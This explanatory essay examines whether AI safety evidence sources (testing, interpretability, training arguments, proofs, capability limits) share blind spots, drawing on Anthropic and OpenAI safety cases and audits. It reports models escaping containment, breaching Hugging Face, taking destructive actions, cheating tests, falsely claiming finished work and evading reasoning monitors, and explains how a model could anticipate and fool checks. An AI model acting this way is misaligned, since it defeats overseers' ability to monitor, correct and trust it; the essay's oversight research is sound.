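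| Failure case | Behavioural testing | Interpretability | Training-process argument | Formal proof | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed goal | Can catch if the model doesn't recognise the test | Can catch if the goal is active during the examination | Misses | Can catch if the harmful act has an exact definition | Contained if no route is open |
| Penalty-avoiding reward seeking | Can catch if the model doesn't expect the check | Can catch if the detector stays out of training | Can catch | Can catch if someone other than the model writes the specification | Not contained |
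| Misgeneralised goal | Can catch if a test includes the new situation | Can catch if the examination includes the new situation | Can catch if someone thinks of the wrong goal | Misses | Contained if the harm needs access that the system lacks |
| Planted behaviour | Can catch if a test includes the trigger | Can catch if the trigger is present, or if the behaviour leaves a trace without it | Can catch if the harmful examples are recognisable | Can catch if the specification forbids the harm | Contained if the harm needs access that the system lacks |
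| Wrong specification | Can catch if someone judges the result by another standard | Misses | Can catch if someone questions the reward rule | Misses | Not contained |
| Later change | Can catch if testers repeat the test | Can catch if the monitoring continues | Misses | Can catch if the proof doesn't depend on what changed | Contained if the change opens no new route |
| Unexpected capability | Can catch if someone tests for it | Can catch if the model uses it during the examination | Misses | Can catch if the proof covers the route | Not contained |

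No row consists only of misses. But 25 of the 35 ratings depend on a condition, so how much the gaps overlap depends mostly on whether those conditions fail together.

### Planted behaviour, where the conditions differ

Take the programming model that writes a security hole whenever a certain firm's name appears in the file. Testers will see the problem only if they happen to include the name in their tests. Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty unless the behaviour leaves a trace on unrelated inputs, as some implanted behaviours do. Someone who screens the training data doesn't need to know the name, but does need to recognise the harmful examples. A developer could require a proof that every program the model writes is free of certain flaws, which would work for any trigger. Isolating the model would achieve little, because customers install its code themselves.

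To get past all of these checks, an attacker would need a rare trigger, training examples that look harmless and a flaw that the specification doesn't mention. Making one check harder to pass can also make another easier for the defender. Lamerton and Roger's models with a hidden loyalty to a politician are an example. The training data included near misses, conversations in which the model refused to help because the activating condition was absent or the politician was a different one. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 1.5% of new conversations that lacked the condition, compared with 22% for a version trained without the near misses.

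An attacker who wants a behaviour narrow enough to escape testing may therefore have to add more unusual material to the training data, which gives a screener more to find. But a monitor that looks only for harmful answers might pass the near misses, because they end in refusals.

Internal tools can also help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, on the document-trained AuditBench models with the milder secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On the demonstration-trained models with the same secrecy training, the rate stayed about the same.

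The best attackers could still defeat most of these methods. The short, harmless-looking answers in *Phantom Transfer* got past every defence the researchers tried on the data, and a cryptographic trigger can make a behaviour impossible to find by trying inputs. A developer facing an attacker who combined both would have to rely mainly on proofs and limits aimed at the harm itself. Most of the sources of evidence would then miss the same behaviour, but only because the attacker had defeated each of them.

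### A wrong specification, where they coincide

The agent that closes support tickets without solving the customers' problems causes harm even when nobody attacks it. Testers who count closed tickets will give it a perfect score, its activations and its reward both point to closing tickets, and the company can prove that it closes them on time. Restricting the agent to the ticket system doesn't prevent the harm, because the harm happens there.

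Even if all this evidence is accurate, it compares the agent with the company's rule, and the rule is wrong. In the joint-miss formula, any source based on this rule has a miss probability of 1 for this failure, so adding a second such source doesn't lower the chance that both miss it.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that even a complete understanding of a model's computation wouldn't solve this problem. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and the effects on other people. The commenter doesn't think any facts inside a model can settle such questions.

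That may be slightly too pessimistic in practice. A probe might show that the agent represents a customer's problem as unsolved when it closes the ticket. But only someone who already thought that solving the problem mattered would see this as a fault.

Behavioural evidence and training-process arguments have more favourable ratings than the others in the row, but both miss the failure unless someone questions the company's rule. Behavioural evidence reveals it if someone judges the results by another standard, as angry customers do. A training-process argument reveals it if someone asks what else the reward rule encourages.

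### Misgeneralised goals and later changes

A misgeneralised goal looks at first like the same kind of problem. To expose the assistant that satisfies whoever is typing, testers have to include a fraudster in their tests, interpretability researchers have to examine the model while a fraudster is using it, and trainers have to realise that the model could learn this goal instead of the intended one. If nobody imagines a fraudster, all three miss the failure.

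The two cases differ once the failure happens. The company never wanted its assistant to help fraudsters, so the first reported incident shows that something is wrong. Testers, interpretability researchers and trainers can all use the incident straight away, and restricted access may have kept the damage small. With the ticket agent, managers can watch the harmful act repeatedly and count each instance as a success. Misgeneralised goals therefore resemble wrong specifications before the first incident, but much less so afterwards.

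The checks all miss later changes for a different reason. Tests, examinations and reviews of the training data all describe the system as it was at the time of the check, so none of them can detect a change that happens afterwards. Suppose a company does four kinds of check on the same day each month, and each would detect a certain harmful change. If the change happens at a random time, the company will find out after 15 days on average, however many checks it does that day. If it spreads the four checks evenly over the month, the average falls to about four days.

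This overlap is much easier to reduce than the one for wrong specifications, because repeating a check requires no new insight. Some evidence also remains valid after the change. For example, the gateway proof still holds when an agent gains new memories.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) addresses a similar question about techniques for aligning a model. It compares seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

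The main finding concerns three techniques that need few resources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. In a variant, an AI system rates the answers instead. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

All three may fail under the same five conditions:

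- AI capabilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- Models become deceptive early in training.
- Narrow training causes broad misalignment.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

The two techniques that can use AI supervisors may also fail if AI systems collude. The only condition that affects none of the three techniques is an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe.

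Dung and Mai treat representation engineering as an exception. This technique finds directions in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty and uses them to change the activations or the training. In their ratings, it fails under only two of the seven conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation, but the three cheap techniques also fail under both. By these ratings, a developer who adds representation engineering to human feedback closes three of the five shared gaps but leaves the two that most resemble concealed and misgeneralised goals. Combining representation engineering with debate leaves only dangerous generalisation as a definite shared gap, so Dung and Mai want more research on whether the two techniques can work together.

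Dung and Mai's ratings of iterated amplification don't agree with their discussion of it. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and the systems learn from the combined result. Dung and Mai rate it in their table as safe from both deception and collusion, but in the discussion they write that it may be prone to deception by the AI systems working on different subtasks, or to collusion among them. They later write that early deception may be a failure mode for every technique they reviewed except debate and Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed system without goals.

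The disagreement between the paper's table and its discussion appears in both the 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026, and it affects one of the paper's recommendations. The paper calls iterated amplification promising partly because it has so few failure modes. It has two in the table but four in the discussion, twice as many as representation engineering.

The comparison is useful evidence that cheap methods can share weaknesses, but it doesn't settle how far sources of evidence miss the same failures. Dung and Mai set safety evaluations aside and mention mathematical guarantees only in a footnote, where they warn that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow. A technique can also fail to remove a problem that a source of evidence detects. For example, human feedback might leave a concealed goal in place while a probe reveals it. Some of their worry about representation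 engineering applies only when developers train on what they find, which may teach a model to deceive better, and not when they only read the activations.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory. They base it on reasoning about each technique rather than on measured failures, and they don't estimate how likely the seven conditions are.

### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano argues that whole families of methods may fail together. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that today's alignment and control methods will "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In a comment, he explains that methods have broken down when developers can't use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

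The estimate leaves out cases where existing methods could have worked but developers applied them badly, which Christiano also considers quite likely. It differs from a forecast of takeover, because if the methods break down, researchers might find new ones, or developers might agree not to build systems they can't control. His overall estimate for an AI takeover is similar, but he calls this a bit of a coincidence.

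Christiano divides most current research into three families. He calls the methods within each family highly correlated and gives a separate reason for concern about each family. For example, attempts to influence how models generalise could all fail if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. Monitoring and control methods could all fail once people can't recognise a malicious act even when an adviser points it out, because they can't trust the adviser.

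He doesn't make the same claim about the third family, methods for detecting misalignment through better tests and interpretability. He objects instead that developers may have no good response to what they detect. So his argument is a reason to expect shared failures among training methods and among control methods, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability would miss the same models as behavioural testing.

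Another commenter objects that there are hardly any existing techniques to break down, since most alignment work just rewards behaviour that looks good. The commenter says, without giving figures, that the recent security incidents happened at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, although the companies invested very differently in alignment. That would suggest that the companies' methods fail similarly.

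Four things could make the conditions in the table fail together: the model may anticipate the checks, human imagination is limited, the situation may have no precedent, and developers may produce the evidence with help from the AI systems they are assessing.

### A model that anticipates every check

Developers publish their methods for finding concealed goals, so a model with such a goal may have learned how they look for it. It can behave well in tests, avoid behaviour in training that would expose the goal, and fail on purpose when developers measure its skills. It might also learn to keep its activations from revealing the goal. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) misled both internal and external audits into confident wrong guesses, though they used only two models and did not try an audit that combined several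 methods.

This cause therefore affects behavioural testing, incentive arguments, inability arguments and, to some degree, interpretability. How much it affects interpretability depends on whether a model can control its activations as well as its words without an experimenter giving it practice.

Interpretability may be useful even when it can't find a model's goal. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training a probe on the activations that drive a model's decisions to tell tests from real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, whether or not it ever does. This gives developers a reason to put less weight on a clean test record, though it doesn't show that the model is misaligned.

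The model's expectations can't give a machine network hardware it lacks or invalidate a correct proof about the gateway. The model also can't interfere with a search of its training data that developers finished before training it. It may still look for mistakes in the limits, so anticipation threatens badly built limits more than sound ones.

### Failures that nobody thought of

Human imagination limits every source of evidence to some extent. Testers choose which situations to try, and interpretability researchers choose which concepts to label. Trainers list the goals a model might learn by mistake. People who write specifications decide what to forbid, and engineers decide which routes to close. If none of them has thought of a certain failure, they can all miss it even if the model isn't deceiving anyone.

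An experiment on a different problem gives some idea of the size of this effect. *MechAudit-40* (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal representations to recognise 40 kinds of attack on the model. The researchers left each kind out of training in turn and measured how often the detectors recognised it. Two detectors based on earlier designs caught 32.1% and 28.1% of these unfamiliar attacks. The paper's own detector caught 81.1%, with false alarms on 0.7% of harmless inputs.

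The two weaker detectors missed 67.9% and 71.9% of the attacks. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some attacks must have escaped both. Even with the smallest possible overlap, the joint miss rate would be about 40%:

$$67.9\% + 71.9\% - 100\% = 39.8\%$$

If their misses were independent, it would be about 49%.

The result for the third detector is also a reason for optimism. With a whole category of related attacks left out of its training, it still caught 78.1% of them. But these attacks come from outside the model, and people had already identified and collected them. A detector that recognises new attacks won't necessarily recognise a new kind of misaligned goal.

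Some methods depend less on imagination because they don't require anyone to list everything that could go wrong. For example, a list of approved addresses blocks every other address, including those that nobody would have thought to put on a list of forbidden ones. A proof about the approved list extends this protection to every possible run. A sparse autoencoder may also find a feature that nobody was looking for, although someone still has to recognise what it means.

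This protection covers only what the engineers considered, so it can fail if, for example, they overlooked a route that bypasses the gateway. A list of permitted actions also doesn't help if the permitted task is itself a mistake.

### Situations without a precedent

Even a failure that everyone has imagined may be too dangerous to test. Developers then have to draw conclusions from substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and models with implanted behaviours. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) points out that someone has to judge how relevant these results are to the real situation, and that people may be systematically bad at this.

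A new situation that tests can't include affects several sources of evidence at once. Interpretability researchers can't check how accurate their tools would be in it, and trainers can't reward good behaviour in it. A formal proof may depend on a world model built from past experience, and an inability argument may depend on tests of a weaker system. If the new situation differs from the old ones in a way that matters, all this evidence may become unreliable together.

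Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training to protect its goals. If many earlier studies had assumed that models couldn't do this, their conclusions would have looked well supported by separate experiments, but the new ability would undermine them all at once. Measuring the correlation among the earlier results would not have revealed this danger.

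This cause affects methods less when they don't require predicting what the model will do, such as a proof about a simple gateway or running the model on a machine without network hardware. Screening the training data can also reveal a planted behaviour without creating the situation that would trigger it.

ARC also hopes to make interpretability less dependent on precedent. In the comments on his essay, Christiano describes a future tool that would use an explanation of how a model works to calculate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. Nobody would have to run a dangerous test. He admits that this would miss a takeover that looked fine even under investigation. Nobody can yet build such a tool for a large model.

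### Evidence made with the help of AI

Developers increasingly use AI systems to produce evidence about other AI systems. Auditing agents write tests and grade the answers. Language models label features, screen training data and write specifications. Under some plans, each generation of AI would do most of the research on whether the next one is safe.

If the helper has a concealed goal, it could sabotage this work. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could also fail with honest helpers. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the tested model. Copies of a model also share the same weights and training, so their mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of separate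 human researchers.

Some errors are already common on hard tasks. According to company figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may change as the work becomes harder to check.

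In one of their examples, ten papers all suggest that the next model has no concealed goal, but they share an untested assumption, such as the same theory of why models behave as they do. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a concealed goal. Each paper would report a reassuring result for every model without a concealed goal, but for only half of the models with one. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would lower the developer's estimate to about 0.02%.

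Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, every model with a concealed goal passes all ten studies. The remaining suspicion is

$$\frac{0.2\,(0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1)}{0.2\,(0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1) + 0.8} \approx 2.5\%$$

That is about 100 times the figure the developer would get by treating the papers as independent. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would lower it only to 2.4%. AI systems can write a hundred papers quickly, so a large body of research may look far more convincing than it should.

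AI help is more trustworthy where people can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems acting as researchers developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted. They also worked on a benchmark they had not been optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But public benchmarks already existed for these failures, so the study gives little reason to trust automated researchers with a failure that nobody has yet defined or measured.

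This cause can affect every source, but not every step. A small proof checker will reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, and an engineer can see that a computer has no network hardware. Steps that require judgement, such as writing a specification or deciding what an experiment implies, are more vulnerable. Christiano worries that people may eventually be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm. False alarms could then make the evidence useless as easily as missed failures could.

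### Why the gaps may still differ

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda values interpretability as a possible source of "de-correlated signal" and also suggests using one method to improve another. For example, researchers could change a model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, then test it again. The blackmail experiment with the J-lens did something very similar, and revealed behaviour that neither ordinary testing nor reading the activations had measured.

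A commenter on the post suggests that experiments may understate the value of internal evidence. Companies work hard to make a commercial model appear friendly, whereas researchers put much less effort into polishing the answers of a model with an implanted behaviour. Prompting may therefore work unusually well in research, and a commercial model's internals might be more reliable evidence than its answers. The AuditBench ranking could then reverse for real products. This is plausible, but no experiment has settled it.

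Limits on capability differ more fundamentally from other sources of evidence, because a sound limit doesn't depend on the system's motives. Another commenter notes that research on controlling untrusted AI systems relies mostly on claims that "the AI can't do X", since training a model to look good does less to undermine them. This reasoning holds for a locked door or a missing cable, but less well for a claim that the model lacks a skill, which developers have to test with the model's cooperation.

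Screening the training data doesn't require the model's cooperation either. In Lamerton and Roger's study, it caught poisoned conversations where most questions to the finished models had failed to reveal the loyalty. The monitor was an AI system, but from a different company than the Qwen models that had learned the loyalty, so a shared flaw is less likely than when a model screens data for its own successor.

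These examples are good evidence that the gaps don't all fall in the same cases, especially for planted behaviour and for concealed goals that can do harm only through a route that engineers can close. They are weaker evidence for the other cases. Screening finds problems that enter through the data, but a goal that develops because of the reward may leave no suspicious document there. The ticket agent can go on closing tickets even when the network is secure and the data is clean.

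## How do developers combine these sources in practice?

Developers have to decide whether to train or release a model before anyone has measured how far the gaps in these sources overlap. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic tried to work out what evidence such a decision would need. Ordinary tests would be weak evidence about the hypothetical model in these sketches, because its developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, fail tests on purpose or mislead the people overseeing it.

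The first sketch uses interpretability, the second uses control, and the third uses an argument about incentives in training. Anthropic invented hypothetical favourable experimental results to see what they would establish, and concluded that none of the sketches "fully succeeds" in addressing the risk of sabotage.

### Two sketches and their assumptions

In the interpretability sketch, developers train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model. A weaker model labels the features, and researchers pick out those related to sabotage. If a moderately concerning feature activates, such as one for deception, the user sees a warning. If a highly concerning feature activates, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan, the session ends. If such alarms occur more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

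Developers also use the features to improve behavioural tests. They strengthen features linked to whether the model treats a statement as true, to make it believe either that it is being tested or that nobody is monitoring it. If it does no better at dangerous tasks when it believes nobody is monitoring it, it probably isn't holding back in tests.

This works only if the features cover all the reasoning that matters, keep their meaning through long sessions and stay inactive in harmless ones. Anthropic points out that a feature for harmful plans might also activate when the model writes about Voldemort. Strengthening a feature might produce activations so unusual that the model detects that something is wrong.

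To avoid missing features, the developers estimate how many documents an attacker would need to plant a behaviour and how many examples a dictionary needs to learn a feature. Then they train the dictionary on enough of the model's training data that it is likely to include that many examples. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour. If the dictionary needs 50 of them, a random quarter of the data will contain enough about 97% of the time. For the largest models in those experiments, a quarter of the data is 65 billion tokens. Anthropic concedes that the real numbers might make this impractical.

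The developers then check the features on three models with implanted bad behaviour. Even if the features detect it in all three, the miss rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, by the formula behind the rule of three. Anthropic adds a contest in which one team builds models with hidden behaviours and another tries to catch them. But such models are expensive to make, and the methods may overfit to them over repeated rounds.

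The incentives sketch has a narrower aim. It argues that training on human feedback hasn't made a model deceptive, so that developers can use the model to monitor others. It makes three assumptions:

- Before this training, the model isn't already consistently deceptive when it monitors or evaluates.
- If the training rewards deceptive reasoning that the model keeps hidden, it also rewards deceptive reasoning that the model writes out.
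- Any change that makes the model more deceptive in use also makes it more deceptive in training.

The developers give the model a private scratchpad that its grader can't see, and adjust the model until its reasoning there is deceptive in 10% to 90% of cases. A weaker model sorts the scratchpads into deceptive and honest ones. If honest answers receive more reward and deception becomes rarer as training continues, the developers conclude that the training doesn't encourage deception.

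Training can strengthen one kind of deception even when deceptive answers earn less reward on average than honest ones. Suppose 50 honest answers earn 1 point each, 45 deceptive answers earn nothing, and 5 deceptive answers of another kind earn 2 points each. Deceptive answers earn only 0.2 points on average, but training would strengthen the kind that earns 2. The developers therefore group similar scratchpads and compare the reward of each group.

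Anthropic says any of the three assumptions can be challenged. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 73%. The scratchpad might also misrepresent the model's real reasoning, and a model that was already deceptive could avoid exploring in training.

Anthropic expected a real safety case to mix these approaches. But both sketches use a weaker model as a judge, to label features in one and to sort scratchpads in the other. If that model can't recognise a subtle form of deception, both lines of evidence may miss it. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, noting that labelling the subtlest features might require a model capable enough to undermine the work. It also says developers should never train a model on a measurement that the safety case needs, unless that training is part of the design.

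### Anthropic relies on behaviour first

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, rely mainly on behavioural evidence. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4a*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview lists pilot use, cheating during training, an automated audit and outside tests as its primary evidence. Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far but probably also its greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.

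The same card describes analyses of the model's internals and a test of whether Claude models favour their own work. hugobowne explains in *Section 4b* that the models graded records of conversations and were sometimes told that Claude had written them. Being told this changed Mythos Preview's grades by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The result is reassuring about bias, but an unbiased grader can still overlook faults it shares with the model it grades.

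Interpretability helps Anthropic understand bad behaviour that people have already seen. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Explaining a rule better could help with a model that doesn't understand it, but is less likely to help with one that knows the rule and breaks it.

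Anthropic also limits what some models learn. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

Anthropic says the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 covered cheating, the ability to sabotage and evaluation awareness, among other subjects. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wouldn't reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

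### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI changed its approach during 2026 as its models failed in ways its tests had not anticipated. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model staff were using for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks for reward. OpenAI calls full safety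 cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposal combines evidence from training, limits on access and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations:

- Developers should clean the training data and avoid rewarding models that cheat.
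- They should track how often models recognise tests, and set levels above which work can't proceed.
- Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it.
- Developers should attack their own containment systems to find gaps and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines don't cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

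By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls on the surrounding system become more important. Evidence about the model's goals therefore matters most when the model has the most opportunity to do harm.

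OpenAI argues that if one layer of protection fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. That depends on the layers failing for different reasons. For example, OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. The models may find routes that engineers never listed, but a model with a concealed goal could find a route and not report it. Both the behavioural tests and the containment would then look better than they are.

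Two other layers weakened in the same model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The post argues that monitoring written reasoning has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, although monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

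OpenAI's leaders seem to recognise the problem. In December, they proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

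### What outside assessors can check

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. The last column of the table gives one way the evidence for each claim could mislead.

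| Claim | Main evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training records | The records contain no situation in which subversion would pay |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Behaviour in tests | The model recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Behaviour in use | The monitors missed the attempts |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests of the monitors | The model can plan without writing the plan down |

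The four claims are not independent reasons for confidence, because the third depends largely on the fourth. If the fourth is false, a lack of recorded attempts shows little about what the models did.

Another assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out.

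Critics object mainly to the assessors' limited access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. But the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Apollo can say in its reports when redactions weaken its conclusions, which partly answers this concern.

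### An alarm without bad behaviour

Interpretability may produce evidence that a model is misaligned even when its behaviour looks fine. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that such evidence probably won't persuade a company to do anything costly, such as withdrawing the model.

Greenblatt imagines a tool that uses a model's internals to predict that a proposed action will have terrible consequences, and that this is probably not an accident. He doubts that people would take strong measures if they still couldn't see how the action would do harm after an explanation, however much evidence supported the tool. He expects the same reaction to a deception probe that gives higher readings when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape.

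In the earlier example, a method raises an alarm on 60% of models with a hidden goal and on 5% of models without one. If one model in 20 has a hidden goal, an alarm raises the probability that a model has one from 5% to about 39%. Most alarms are therefore false, which gives sceptics some reason to hesitate. A company might not abandon a product on that evidence, but a 39% chance of a hidden goal easily justifies restricting the model while someone investigates.

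Greenblatt thinks internal findings can help researchers find behavioural proof, meaning a situation in which the model does something obviously terrible. In the blackmail test, for example, the model attempted blackmail only after researchers had removed the directions connected with testing.

But a sceptic could blame the blackmail on the change to the model. Greenblatt also warns that researchers who search hard enough might make any model look misaligned. They could reduce this doubt by searching just as hard in models they have no reason to suspect.

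An alarm can also be useful without convincing everyone. Staff who trust the alarm can tighten safeguards, and researchers can use the detector to compare ways of preventing misalignment. One reader of the essay asks whether this would teach models to evade the detector. Another thinks interpretability researchers should learn to explain their findings better.

Greenblatt also suggests advance commitments, perhaps even binding contracts. These seem especially promising because a company would decide what evidence is enough before it had a particular product to protect. One such commitment would be the rule in Anthropic's interpretability sketch to withdraw a model after more than a handful of alarms.

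OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's monitoring system. After the probes flag something, reviewer models examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false.

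When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the new safeguards. In September, the system also flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes.

A probe's alarm may still lead to no action if the reviewers see nothing wrong. Suppose the probes and the reviewers each catch 90% of attacks, and their misses are independent. If people act when either raises an alarm, they miss 1% of attacks. If people show the reviewers only what the probes flag, and act only when the reviewers agree, they miss 19%.

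The second arrangement greatly reduces false alarms. If each layer independently flags 5% of harmless sessions, requiring both lowers the rate to 0.25%, compared with almost 10% when either is enough. But it discards the cases where internal evidence would add most. A developer could have people examine a random sample of the rejected alarms to estimate how often the reviewers dismiss a real problem that people can recognise.

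### What safety engineers would add

The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea without enough of the method behind it. They direct this criticism partly at *Safety Cases*, a founding paper that focuses on the decision to deploy a model.

In their view, AI researchers too often test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found no problem. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety. Without that continuous work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve what a company has already decided to do.

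OpenAI's later proposals partly address this, because they cover training and require a review before each new stage. One of Feakins and colleagues' own examples also has a gap. To reduce the risk that a model helps someone make weapons, they suggest training it on human feedback and then using deliberative alignment, which trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. A model that games its training might defeat both methods, because both rely on training.

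Several of the methods they recommend could still help developers check whether two lines of evidence are independent. One is Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that connects each safety claim to the arguments and evidence for it. Suppose an auditing agent and a probe both find no hidden goal. If developers write the assumptions under each result, they may find that both results assume implanted behaviours resemble natural ones. They would then know not to multiply the two miss rates.

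A hazard log lists possible harms and what people have done about each, and engineers keep it up to date for as long as the system exists. If the log also recorded assumptions, developers who discovered a mislabelled set of training examples could look up every claim that depended on that set. According to IT之家, OpenAI similarly recommends that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing data or grading answers.

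Engineers also set safety integrity levels, which require more risk reduction for more serious hazards. For the worst hazards, AI developers could require at least two lines of evidence that share no known assumptions. If that isn't possible, a named person would have to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

These methods wouldn't measure how often two sources miss the same failure, and people can only write down the assumptions they notice. But safety engineers start by listing the ways people could be harmed, which could reveal that the specification the other checks rely on is wrong. For the ticket agent, an engineer might list "a customer's problem remains unsolved" as a hazard before anyone decided to reward closed tickets. The company would then need evidence from its customers before it could call the agent safe.
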